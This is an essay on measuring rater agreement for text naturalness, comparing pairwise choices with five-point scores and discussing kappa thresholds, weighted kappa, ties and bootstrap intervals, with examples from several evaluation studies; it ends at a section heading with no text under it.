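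Pauli and colleagues reject the premise of the relative task because they think raters can judge whether a text is fluent without seeing the source. That is true if the researcher only wants to know whether an output reads well, not how it compares with human writing.

Later work has kept the layout of the relative task more than its question. In *HyperStyler* (2026), a study of rewriting texts in the style of a particular author, annotators who have passed a three-question test see the source and the output unlabelled and in random order. After reading eight examples of the target author's work, they choose which text that author is more likely to have written, not which is more natural.

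*AuthorMix* (2026), another study of author style, has raters judge fluency as a yes-or-no question and style as a choice between two texts. Raw agreement was 0.70 for fluency and 0.56 for style, and Krippendorff's alpha was low for both, at 0.19 and 0.11. Raters found most rewrites grammatical, so the fluency labels were heavily skewed, which lowers alpha. Raters agreed less on the two-way choice, probably because telling two authors apart is much harder than spotting a bad sentence.

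## What does a threshold do to absolute scores and their kappa?

Mir and colleagues applied two thresholds to the same absolute scores, and the average κ fell from 0.312 at τ = 2 to 0.170 at τ = 3.

Even after correcting for chance, κ for five labels isn't comparable with κ for two, because a longer list of answers leaves more room for near misses, which Fleiss' kappa counts as full disagreements. For example, two raters who both find a sentence rather poor may give it a 2 and a 3. Near misses like this can't happen when raters choose between two texts.

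Thresholding the scores first takes four steps:

1. Choose τ. On a five-point scale it can be 2, 3, 4 or 5, since every text would count as natural at τ = 1.
2. Replace each rater's score with "natural" if it is τ or higher, and with "unnatural" if it is lower.
3. Count how many raters ended up with each label for each text.
4. Calculate κ from these counts, as for any task with two labels.

The second step applies to each rater's score separately. If the researcher averaged the scores first, each text would have only one label, so there would be no agreement to measure.

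### Six texts and four cuts

Suppose three raters score six texts. The table gives made-up scores and shows how many raters count as calling each text natural at each threshold.

| Text | Scores | τ = 2 | τ = 3 | τ = 4 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 4, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
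| F | 5, 5, 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

These counts give the following kappas:

| Labels | "Natural" votes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores, no cut | – | 0.278 | 0.210 | 0.09 |
| Cut at τ = 2 | 15 of 18 | 0.778 | 0.722 | 0.20 |
| Cut at τ = 3 | 12 of 18 | 0.778 | 0.556 | 0.50 |
| Cut at τ = 4 | 7 of 18 | 0.778 | 0.525 | 0.53 |
| Cut at τ = 5 | 3 of 18 | 0.778 | 0.722 | 0.20 |

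Only 5 of the 18 pairs of scores match exactly, so κ for the five labels is close to zero. But the raters were never more than two points apart, and 10 of the 13 disagreements were by one point. After a threshold is applied, two scores disagree only if they fall on opposite sides of it, so observed agreement is much higher in the last four rows.

The raters split over exactly two texts at every cut, so observed agreement stays the same. Only the label balance changes, from 83% "natural" at τ = 2 to 17% at τ = 5. More lopsided labels raise chance agreement and so lower κ, which alone accounts for the difference between 0.20 and 0.53. A researcher could therefore make the absolute task look bad by reporting τ = 2 or good by reporting τ = 4.

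The low values are still correct. At τ = 2, there is no text that all three raters call unnatural, so we have no evidence that they can agree that a text is unnatural. Adding two texts that everyone scores 1 would raise κ from 0.20 to 0.64 at τ = 2, but only from 0.20 to 0.24 at τ = 5. κ at a given threshold therefore depends on how many texts in the sample lie clearly on each side of it. In the 2019 study, κ was higher at τ = 2 than at τ = 3 for all three systems. Perhaps the raters agreed more easily on which outputs deserved a 1 than on what separates a 2 from a 3, but without the distribution of scores this is a guess.

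### Merging labels can raise κ or lower it

A threshold merges labels, which can raise or lower κ, though researchers often notice it going up. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that when two raters use three or more categories, merging some pair of labels raises κ and merging some other pair lowers it, provided that at least two kinds of disagreement occur with different frequencies.

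The proof uses a condition that Schouten published in 1986. Merging labels i and j raises κ if

Dᵢⱼ / Eᵢⱼ > (1 − P̄) / (1 − Pe)

Dᵢⱼ is the share of items on which one rater chose i and the other chose j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The right-hand side is the same ratio for all disagreements combined. It is therefore an average of the ratios for the separate pairs of labels, so if some pairs are above it, others must be below.

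In the six-text example, the overall ratio of observed to expected disagreement is 0.91. Three pairs of ratings combine a 1 with a 2, where chance predicts one, so the ratio for those scores is 3 and merging them raises κ from 0.09 to 0.24. No pair combines a 1 with a 5, so merging those scores lowers κ to 0.02. Merging neighbouring scores usually raises κ, because raters confuse them most, but the ratio for 3 and 4 is 0.90, just below the overall ratio, so merging them lowers κ slightly, from 0.086 to 0.083.

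The theorem's stated conditions aren't quite sufficient. Suppose two raters agree on half of the items because the answer is obvious, and label the other half at random, using the labels in the same proportions as on the obvious items. Every pair of labels then has the same ratio, so merging labels doesn't change κ. Real ratings rarely fit this pattern exactly.

Merging classes can change κ a lot. In one of Warrens's examples, a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and their sons has five classes and a κ of 0.182. Setting the first class against the other four raises κ to 0.406. Grouping classes 1, 3 and 5 against 2 and 4 lowers it to −0.282. The second grouping makes no sense on an ordered scale, and a threshold could never produce it, because a threshold merges only neighbouring classes. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that some threshold will lower κ, and in the six-text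 example all four thresholds raise it.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters, but the 2019 study had three. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extended the 2010 theorem to several coefficients for three or more raters. These coefficients all calculate chance agreement from each rater's own label shares. Fleiss' kappa isn't one of them because it pools the shares across raters, but the 2010 theorem still covers it. If we list every pair of ratings of the same text twice, once in each order, and put the whole list into a single two-way table, Cohen's kappa for that table equals Fleiss' kappa for the original ratings.

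The same merger can also raise one coefficient and lower another. Warrens used the grades that three pathologists gave to 118 slides on a five-grade scale. With grades 1 and 2 already merged, adding grade 3 to them lowered a kappa based on pairs of raters from 0.468 to 0.440, but raised a kappa that counts only unanimous agreement from 0.432 to 0.441.

The 2010 paper warns against merging labels for statistical reasons alone, because the new scale may be more reliable but no longer measure anything meaningful. Cutting a naturalness scale at τ = 2 runs that risk, because the "natural" label then includes every text that a rater placed above the worst grade.

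### An average over all the cuts

Researchers don't have to pick one threshold. Linearly weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, in proportion to how near they are. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, showed, building on a result by Vanbelle and Albert, that this coefficient combines the kappas from every possible cut:

weighted κ = Σ wτ κτ / Σ wτ, where wτ = 1 − Pe at that cut

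On a five-point scale, one cut separates scores of 3 and 4, two cuts separate 3 and 5, and all four separate 1 and 5. Adding up the disagreements over all the cuts therefore penalises each pair of scores in proportion to the distance between them.

Warrens illustrates the result with two of the pathologists:

| Cut | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 2 | 0.924 | 0.652 | 0.781 | 0.348 |
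| τ = 3 | 0.839 | 0.520 | 0.664 | 0.480 |
| τ = 4 | 0.847 | 0.718 | 0.459 | 0.282 |
| τ = 5 | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.655 | 0.074 |

The weighted average of κ across the four thresholds is 0.649. Without a threshold, κ for the five grades is 0.498. Three of the thresholds raise it, and the one at τ = 4 lowers it. The pathologists agreed about equally often at τ = 3 and τ = 4, but κ was 0.2 lower at τ = 4, where the labels were less balanced. The threshold at τ = 5 has the highest observed agreement and hardly counts towards the average, because very few slides were on its far side.

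According to the paper, similar results hold for Fleiss' statistic, so the method also works with three raters and pooled labels. For the six texts, linearly weighted κ is 0.40, which summarizes the absolute task more fairly than either 0.20 or 0.53. A researcher can't raise it by choosing a convenient threshold. It is also reasonable to compare it with κ for a two-way choice, since it is an average of two-label kappas.

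It still depends on the choice to count every step on the scale equally. Quadratic weights penalise large gaps more heavily and would give 0.64 for the same six texts, but that figure isn't an average of the kappas at the cuts with these weights.

### What the cut throws away

A cut at τ = 2 gives scores of 2 and 5 the same label, even though they are very different. Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa for two raters, calculated in 1983 that cutting a continuous scale in two can lose a lot of information.

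In an idealised case, two raters' impressions of naturalness follow bell curves and correlate at 0.70. A threshold that counts half of the texts as natural for each rater gives an observed agreement of 0.75 and a κ of 0.49. A threshold that counts 90% as natural raises observed agreement to 0.89 but lowers κ to 0.41, even though the raters' impressions are just as close. κ falls less than in the six-text example because here observed agreement rises along with chance agreement.

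In the absolute task, applying a threshold removes detail from the raters' scores before the researcher measures agreement. A relative task with two answers has no such detail to remove, because raters never say how much better one text is.

Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The effect of number of rating scale categories*, appear to offer direct evidence against using two labels. They simulated two raters judging 200 cases on scales with 2 to 100 points, with 10,000 runs for each condition, and measured reliability with a coefficient equivalent to quadratically weighted kappa. Reliability was always lowest with two points, rose most sharply from two to three, and kept rising until about seven, after which it hardly changed. For example, when the raters gave identical scores 60% of the time, reliability was 0.54 on a seven-point scale and 0.59 on a 100-point scale.

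This finding doesn't mean that cutting a five-point scale will lower κ. Cicchetti and colleagues held exact agreement constant while they changed the number of points, but giving identical scores 60% of the time shows extraordinary consistency on a 100-point scale and is only slightly better than tossing coins with two equally common labels. Cutting a real set of scores raises exact agreement, as it did in the six-text example, from 0.278 to 0.778. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how many points to offer raters than about the effect of merging points afterwards. Even then, it assumes that raters' exact agreement won't fall on a longer scale, which seems optimistic.

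### "Natural" and "more natural than the source"

Mir and colleagues read a score of τ or more as a preference for the output over its source, so at τ = 2 a score of 2 for the Tempe sentence counts as a preference for it over the human-written complaint. That is correct only if the same rater would give the source a 1, or "not natural at all", which is an odd assumption about a sentence that a person wrote. Raising τ helps with this pair but can misclassify others. A strict rater might give the source "the girls up front incompetent" a 2, in which case an output that scores 3 is an improvement, but τ = 4 would count it as a loss. The correct threshold for an output is one point above the score that the same rater would give its source, so it varies by pair and by rater. If the 2019 raters had also scored the sources, the researchers could have derived each rater's preference from the two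 scores, without a fixed τ.

The wrong name doesn't change κ, which would be the same if the labels were "2 or more" and "1". But one kappa measures agreement on whether a text is better than the worst grade, and the other measures agreement on whether it is better than a particular human sentence. Raters could agree more on the second question because it is easier to answer for these texts, whether or not comparing is a better way to judge naturalness.

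The mismatch distorts the comparison with classifiers more. A classifier may well choose the complaint over the Tempe sentence, and a rater who gives the Tempe sentence a 2 would probably agree. But a cut at τ = 2 turns the rater's score into a win for the output, so the pair counts as a disagreement between human and classifier. Such relabelling could explain some of the absolute task's poor match with the classifiers.

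### Higher at τ = 2 and at τ = 3

The relative task had a higher κ than the absolute task at both thresholds for all three systems, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which of the two thresholds is used. But both thresholds use the same scores from the same raters, so the second result isn't new evidence.

Other thresholds were possible, and the choice can affect κ. İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, had three language models rate 166 proposals from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with three levels of support among surgeons. They had to merge the five scores into three groups to do this, and the table shows the linearly weighted κ for each grouping they tried.

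| Grouping of scores | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 0.191 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| 1–3, 4, 5 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.312 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5 | 0.292 | 0.373 | 0.290 |

Claude agreed best with the surgeons under the first grouping, and Gemini under the other two. Observed agreement under the first grouping was almost the same for all three models (0.506 to 0.518), so even there kappa mostly reflects how often each model used the top scores. İyigün and colleagues concluded that their weighted kappas couldn't be used to rank the models.

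The 2019 result could reverse in the same way if κ were high enough at the missing cuts, τ = 4 and τ = 5. κ fell from τ = 2 to τ = 3 but may have risen afterwards, as it did for the two pathologists at the fourth cut after falling through the first three. Linearly weighted κ is a weighted average of κ at the four cuts, so a relative κ higher than all four would also be higher than linearly weighted κ. If the four cuts had equal weight, linearly weighted κ for CAAE would match the relative task only if κ at the two missing cuts averaged 0.90. For ARAE the average would have to be above 1, which is impossible. For DAR it would have to be 0.37, which is higher than either of its known values (0.201 and 0.103) but attainable. The weights are unlikely to be exactly equal, and the missing cuts would count for more if most scores were high. Even so, the relative task's higher κ looks safe for ARAE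 and probably for CAAE.

A higher κ doesn't necessarily mean that raters agreed more often, because κ also depends on how balanced the labels are. CAAE's relative κ of 0.579 corresponds to observed agreement of 0.79 if the labels were balanced. Its absolute κ of 0.321 at τ = 2 corresponds to 0.66 with balanced labels, but to 0.78 if 80% of the scores were on one side of the threshold. In the second case, raters would have agreed almost equally often in both tasks, and nearly all of the gap in κ would come from label balance. Telling which case is closer to the truth would require the distribution of scores, which is unpublished.

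## How can both tasks be compared on the same pairs of texts?

Researchers can compare the two tasks without a threshold if each rater scores both texts in a pair. The text with the higher score is that rater's induced preference, and equal scores count as a tie. Raters also compare the same two texts directly and can choose a tie. Both tasks then give each pair one of the same three labels, and researchers calculate κ for each task.

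Suppose three raters score DAR's "great place for communication" sentence and the human complaint it came from:

| Rater | Output | Source | Output cut at τ = 3 | Induced preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | Natural | Source |
| Second | 2 | 3 | Unnatural | Source |
| Third | 3 | 4 | Natural | Source |

A cut at τ = 3 splits the raters two to one, even though all three rate the source one point higher than the output. The second rater is just stricter, and comparing each rater's two scores removes that difference. At τ = 2 the raters would agree on the wrong answer, since all three would count as preferring the output.

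Translation researchers already convert pairs of scores into better, worse or equal, for example in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) and *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). For naturalness, the main extra work is that raters must also score the human source texts, preferably mixed in with the outputs so that nobody can tell which is which.

### One panel of experts, two tasks

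A closely matched test of the two tasks uses paintings rather than text. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PPAINT, a collection of expert judgements of 150 Chinese paintings. It covers flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting, with 50 paintings and a separate panel of five experts for each category. The experts judged brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

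Each expert first scored every painting in the category from 1 to 5 on each quality. After two days' rest, the experts compared the paintings in pairs on the same qualities, choosing one or calling a tie. Each panel judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 paintings. Both tasks therefore used the same experts, paintings and qualities. The 2019 naturalness study can't show that the same raters did both of its tasks.

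Zhao and colleagues measured agreement first in each task's own labels and then after turning the scores into induced preferences on the 612 pairs. These are averages over the 15 combinations of category and quality:

| Measure | Direct choices | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts agree, own labels | 42.4% | 5.7% |
| All five experts agree, same pairs and labels | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four agree, own labels | 65.6% | 23.1% |
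| At least four agree, same pairs and labels | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Fleiss' κ, same pairs and labels | 0.373 | 0.306 |

When each task kept its own labels, raters were unanimous over seven times as often in their direct choices as in their scores, a gap of 36.7 percentage points. The gap shrank to 13.7 points when both tasks were compared on the same pairs with the same labels. Almost two thirds of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing five possible scores for a single text with three possible answers for a pair. Five people answering at random would all give the same answer once in 625 times with five equally likely labels, but once in 81 times with three.

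The experts also differed in how severely they scored, which is another reason the raw scores looked so bad. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they had studied reference paintings for each point on the scale and could look at them again while scoring.

After the conversion, raters still agreed more on the direct choices, but by a smaller margin. Their κ was 0.067 higher, and the difference in Krippendorff's alpha was almost the same (0.373 against 0.309). Zhao and colleagues don't report κ for the raw scores, so we can tell how much the conversion narrowed the gap in unanimity, but not how much it narrowed the gap in κ.

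Zhao and colleagues also report a larger advantage for comparisons on Kendall's W, at 0.795 against 0.697 for scores. W is calculated from each expert's ranking of all 50 paintings. To get these rankings from the comparisons, they used Elo, a rating method from chess. Each painting was in about 24 comparisons per quality but received only one score from each expert. Averaging over 24 judgements greatly reduces noise, so the difference in W partly reflects the amount of data. The κ for induced preferences avoids this problem because it is calculated from separate pairs.

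In a separate calculation, the advantage in W was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for coloration. Naturalness is probably more like the first two, since raters have to weigh several things at once, but we can't infer from paintings how large the gain would be for text.

### Why the remaining gap is uncertain

In PPAINT, the experts scored every painting on all five qualities before they compared any. After two days, they may have forgotten their scores but still remembered the paintings, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity could have affected the comparisons. Practice could have raised agreement in whichever task came second. Fatigue could have lowered it, since the comparisons took most of the experts' time. If half of each panel had started with the comparisons, the researchers could have separated the effect of the task from the effect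 of the order.

The direct choices had the higher κ in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. If the tasks were equal and the 15 comparisons were independent, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 3.5% of the time. But there were only three panels and three sets of paintings, and an expert's opinions about a painting's composition and its overall quality are surely related, so the evidence is weaker than 12 out of 15 suggests. Zhao and colleagues give no interval for the difference in κ.

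Every expert also chose the painting labelled A in more than half of the comparisons (52.8% to 70.0%). Perhaps the better paintings tended to come first in the list of pairs. The experts may also have favoured one side of the screen, which would make them agree for a reason unrelated to the paintings. The explanation matters because scores for single paintings can't have this bias, but we can't tell from the published rates alone which one is right.

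### Ties from a coarse scale

A rater may think one text is slightly better and still give both a 4. Suppose three raters all slightly prefer the source. Two score both texts 4, and the third scores the output 4 and the source 5. Their induced preferences are two ties and one vote for the source, so only one pair of raters out of three agrees. This disagreement comes from rounding their judgments to points on the scale, and in a direct comparison all three might have chosen the source.

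How often a rater gives two texts the same score depends on how the rater uses the scale. If the scores of the two texts are unrelated, the chance of a tie is the sum of the squared shares of each score, as for chance agreement. This is 20% for a rater who uses all five scores equally, and 31% for a rater who gives half of the texts a 4 and spreads the rest evenly over the other scores. Ties become more common as outputs improve, because more texts receive the top scores.

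PPAINT probably has many such ties. One expert gave an extreme score, 1 or 5, in 81% of cases. Even if half of these were 1s and half were 5s, that expert's scores would tie in about a third of all possible pairs. In the direct comparisons, no expert called a tie more than 25.7% of the time, and at least one never called a tie. Part of the remaining gap in κ may therefore come from the five-point scale, and a finer scale might have narrowed it.

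Earlier work with text shows how much ties can matter. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowd workers judged answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Some workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and others chose between two answers or called them equal. On 500 pairs, ties made up 40.8% of the results from scores and 30.9% of the direct choices. The two tasks gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem.

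In most mismatches between the scores and the direct choices, one task produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of pairs, while the two tasks favoured opposite answers in another 14.2%. Agreement between the tasks was still poor, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.11, calculated from the published percentages.

The tasks had separate groups of 13 workers, so some of the mismatch came from different people rather than the form of the question. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's direct choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the two tasks agree 63.1% of the time. Changing the task therefore seems to have made little more difference than changing the worker, although combined judgements should be steadier than one person's.

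Bansal and colleagues also had workers see two answers together and score both. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. They suggest that seeing a second answer may have changed what workers paid attention to. But they didn't repeat the separate scoring, so we don't know how often the preferences from two rounds of it would have differed.

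Researchers can handle ties in several ways:

- They can allow ties in both tasks and count them as a third label, as Zhao and colleagues did. *Ties Matter* (2023) takes a similar approach to automatic translation scores, which get credit for correctly predicting a tie.
- They can drop the tied pairs. This usually removes the hardest comparisons, so it can make the remaining scores look more reliable than they are.
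- They can use a finer scale and count small differences as ties. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) sets a minimum gap in this way for automatic scores, after finding that 55.7% of pairs of human scores were tied on average.

Counting ties as a third label is the fairest way to compare the tasks, provided raters can also call a tie in the direct comparison. If they had to pick one text, the scores would have three labels and the direct choices two. Requiring a minimum gap between scores would bring back a version of the threshold problem, because the researcher could change κ by changing the gap. If the purpose is a fine-grained ranking rather than a measure of agreement, ties are a disadvantage of scoring. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) concludes that comparisons need far fewer judgements than scores on a coarse scale.

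### The same conversion with models as raters

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) applied the conversion to language models. Counterspeech means replying to hateful posts to challenge them, rather than removing them. Twelve openly available models judged human-written replies on relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness (whether someone could post the reply without editing it). Each model scored replies one at a time and also chose between two replies or called a tie. Using three prompt styles gave 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality.

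Alali and colleagues turned each model's scores into induced preferences, then compared these and the model's direct choices with labels from human experts. Neither task was significantly better overall (p = 0.073 for pairs of replies to the same post and p = 0.188 for pairs of replies to different posts). Direct choices did better in slightly more than half of the combinations, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the tasks are equal.

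One reason is that many models barely used the scale. Four of the twelve gave every reply the lowest score in 47 of their 48 combinations. In those 47, every induced preference was a tie, which makes κ exactly 0. The same models did vary their answers when comparing two replies.

Some models did vary their scores, and for them scoring could work better than choosing directly. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged coherence without example answers in its prompt, κ was 0.353 for the converted scores and 0.245 for the direct choices. The difference was 0.107, with a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.163. This was the best result for converted scores among the pairs of replies to the same post, so it probably overstates the advantage of scoring. The interval doesn't account for picking the best of 144 combinations.

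The expert labels also favoured scoring. The experts had scored single replies, mostly from 1 to 5, and had never compared two. Alali and colleagues derived the "correct" preference from those scores with the same conversion. About half of the labels for replies to the same post were ties. Some of these ties must be pairs in which an expert would have chosen a winner if asked directly. On those pairs, a model would be marked wrong for choosing the expert's winner and right for giving both replies the same score. Alali and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how well models match direct human preferences.

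The κ in this study also measures how well one model matches the experts, while the κ in PPAINT measures how well several raters agree with one another. The study is therefore weak evidence about human raters, but it shows that the advantage of comparing can disappear or even reverse when both tasks have the same labels.

### An interval for the difference

A gap of 0.067 between two kappas could be a real difference or an accident of which items the researcher happened to choose. Resampling, or bootstrapping, gives a rough idea of which. For two tasks on the same pairs of texts, it works like this:

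1. Draw a random sample of pairs from the study, with replacement, until it is as large as the original. Some pairs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate κ for the direct choices and κ for the induced preferences on this same sample, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Both kappas must come from the same sample because they usually rise and fall together. A sample with many obvious pairs raises agreement in both tasks, and subtracting one kappa from the other removes much of this shared variation. Suppose each κ in PPAINT had a hypothetical standard error of 0.03. If the kappas were uncorrelated, the margin of error for their difference would be 0.083, and the gap of 0.067 could easily be due to chance. If their correlation were 0.5, the margin would be 0.059, and the confidence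 interval for the difference would just exclude zero.

The procedure above treats pairs as independent, but they often aren't. In a style transfer study, several systems may rewrite the same source text, and if raters disagree about that source, they will probably disagree about every pair that contains it. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) describes a version that resamples whole clusters. The researcher draws source texts at random and keeps all the pairs from each one. Alali and colleagues did this with hateful posts and their replies, using 10,000 resamples.

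In Vanbelle's simulations, ignoring clustering produced far too many false positives once the items within a cluster were moderately similar. The usual formula for clustered data multiplies the variance by 1 + r(n − 1), where n is the number of items per cluster and r is the correlation among them. With four outputs per source and an r of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large and the confidence interval about 1.6 times as wide.

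PPAINT is harder to resample because every pair contains two paintings, each of which also appears in about 23 other pairs. Resampling the 612 pairs as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow. One option is to draw 50 paintings with replacement and keep the judged pairs among them, counting a pair more than once if its paintings are drawn more than once. Each sample should keep all five qualities together, since the same experts judged them on the same paintings.

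Resampling works less well in small studies and when agreement is close to perfect. κ can't exceed 1, so the resampled values cluster just below that limit. Francq, Boachie and Vidmar (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, warn that cutting off the distribution like this can bias the interval and make it exclude zero too often. Resampling texts also doesn't account for the choice of raters. Five experts, or three crowd workers, are too few to resample reliably, so the interval shows how much the result might change with other texts but the same raters.

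## Do other studies of generated text find the same?

Other studies find the same only in part. Raters usually agree more about whether a text is clear when they can compare it with another text. The results for fluency and naturalness conflict. Three paired experiments from 2010 found no real gain in agreement, and a 2018 study found a large one but changed several things at once.

### Clarity gained and fluency didn't

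Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran a relative and an absolute version of three experiments. The texts came from three kinds of program. One chose how to refer to people in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Another wrote wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. The third described one picture among several so that a reader could pick it out, as in "the small blue fan". In each experiment, raters judged how clear the text was and how well it read. (The second quality was called fluency in two experiments and readability in the other, and clarity was called adequacy for the pictures, but the explanations given to raters were very similar.)

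In the relative task, raters saw two texts and moved a slider from the middle towards the better one, moving it further for a stronger preference. In the absolute task, they scored one text from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or placed it on an unmarked line. The table gives Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking.

| Texts | Quality | Absolute task | Relative task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
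| Wikipedia openings | Clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 | +0.174 |
| Wind forecasts | Clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 | +0.129 |
| Picture descriptions | Adequacy | 0.471 | 0.573 | +0.102 |
| Wikipedia openings | Fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 | −0.035 |
| Wind forecasts | Readability | 0.533 | 0.542 | +0.009 |
| Picture descriptions | Fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 | −0.022 |

Comparing texts raised agreement on clarity every time but barely raised it for fluency. This is evidence against a general rule that raters agree more about naturalness when they compare texts, because fluency is much closer to naturalness than clarity is. Fluency and naturalness aren't quite the same, since fluency is about whether a text reads well and naturalness is about whether a person could have written it.

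The Wikipedia experiment most resembles the 2019 naturalness study, because raters compared every system's text with the human original, placed at random on the left or right. They agreed slightly less on fluency than raters in the absolute task did. The two texts differed only in how they referred to people, so neither was likely to be badly broken. In that respect, the pairs were more like DAR's rewrites than ARAE's. The relative task also used colours to show which references differed between the two texts, while the absolute task showed all references in the same colour.

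W measures a somewhat different kind of agreement from Fleiss' kappa in the 2019 study. In two of the three absolute tasks, each output had only one rater, so there was no agreement on individual outputs to measure. W can only measure whether raters put the *systems* in the same order. Two people could agree that one system is more fluent than another and still disagree about many individual sentences.

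Each rater of the wind forecasts judged each system twice in the absolute task but saw it in ten comparisons in the relative task. For the picture descriptions, it was 14 judgments and 28 comparisons. The extra data should have raised agreement in the relative task, yet agreement on fluency stayed about the same. The extra data may also explain some of the rise in agreement on clarity, but not for the Wikipedia texts, where both tasks had 300 trials and agreement on clarity rose the most.

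The raters were also different people. Ten linguistics students did each version of the Wikipedia experiment. University staff scored the forecasts, and linguistics students compared them. For the pictures, 8 students gave scores and 28 made comparisons. The number of raters affects W, because random rankings produce an average W of 0.125 with 8 raters and 0.036 with 28. Converting W to the average rank correlation between two raters removes this effect. For fluency, the correlation is 0.63 in the absolute task and 0.64 in the relative task, so the small fall in the table disappears. For adequacy, it rises from 0.40 to 0.56, a larger gain than the one in W.

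W also ignores rater severity. On the unmarked line, differences between raters accounted for about 12% of the variation in fluency scores, as much as differences between systems did. For adequacy, raters accounted for about 9% and systems for only 5%. The raters used different parts of the line but ranked the systems in similar orders, so W for fluency was still fairly high. If several people had scored each output, a kappa based on a threshold would have counted many of these differences in severity as disagreement, and the relative task might have shown higher agreement on fluency as well. The 2010 and 2019 results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

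Belz and Kow favour comparison partly because of W and partly because it showed more significant differences between systems. On readability for the forecasts, 32 of 55 possible pairs differed significantly in the relative task, up from 23 in the absolute task. On fluency for the pictures, 22 of 28 did, up from 15. However, the relative versions of those two experiments had 2.5 and 3.5 times as many trials. In the Wikipedia experiment, where both versions had the same number of trials, the count for fluency fell from 27 to 24 of 45.

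### Ranking, continuous scales and separate questions

The best evidence for judging naturalness by comparing texts comes from *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018). They took 100 restaurant descriptions from each of three systems in the E2E contest and had three crowd workers judge each one. They again used the native-speaker question to measure naturalness.

They tried three rating methods: a six-point scale; magnitude estimation, in which raters score each text in proportion to a reference sentence; and RankME, which combines magnitude estimation with a ranking of the systems' outputs. They also asked about the three qualities either together in one task or in separate tasks. The table gives the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts.

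| Quality | Questions | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Together | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | Separate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | Together | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Overall quality | Separate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | Together | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness | Separate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

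With separate questions, reliability for naturalness rose from 0.12 to 0.42. Half of this gain came with the move from the six-point scale to magnitude estimation, and the other half came when ranking was added. Magnitude estimation introduced both a continuous scale and a reference sentence. Since the reference sentence also gave raters something to compare with, we can't tell how much of the first half came from the change of scale.

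Asking separate questions mattered just as much. Moving from joint to separate questions raised agreement by 0.31 for RankME, 0.30 for magnitude estimation and 0.05 for the six-point scale. Either change alone left agreement low, at 0.11 for RankME with joint questions and 0.12 for the six-point scale with separate questions. A researcher who adds a ranking to a long questionnaire shouldn't expect the 0.42 that RankME reached with separate questions.

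Raters who judged naturalness separately also didn't see the facts about the restaurant, as in the E2E contest. Either the separate question or the missing facts could have raised agreement.

The pattern across qualities is nearly the reverse of the one in 2010. With separate questions, RankME improved agreement on naturalness and overall quality but made hardly any difference for informativeness (whether the text includes all the useful facts). With joint questions, agreement on informativeness was lower with RankME than on the plain scale. So comparison can help with judgments of language, and it doesn't always help with judgments of content. In both studies, the qualities that gained most were ones on which raters had agreed poorly in the absolute task.

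The higher reliability for naturalness had limited practical value. None of the three methods produced a clear ranking of the systems on naturalness, perhaps because the systems were about equally natural. With separate questions, RankME's naturalness scores also had almost no correlation (−0.04) with its scores for overall quality, which is a little strange because raters were told to consider grammar and fluency when judging quality. Raters had begun to agree when they scored naturalness, but whatever they were agreeing on evidently played little part in other raters' judgments of quality.

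### A human story next to GPT-2's

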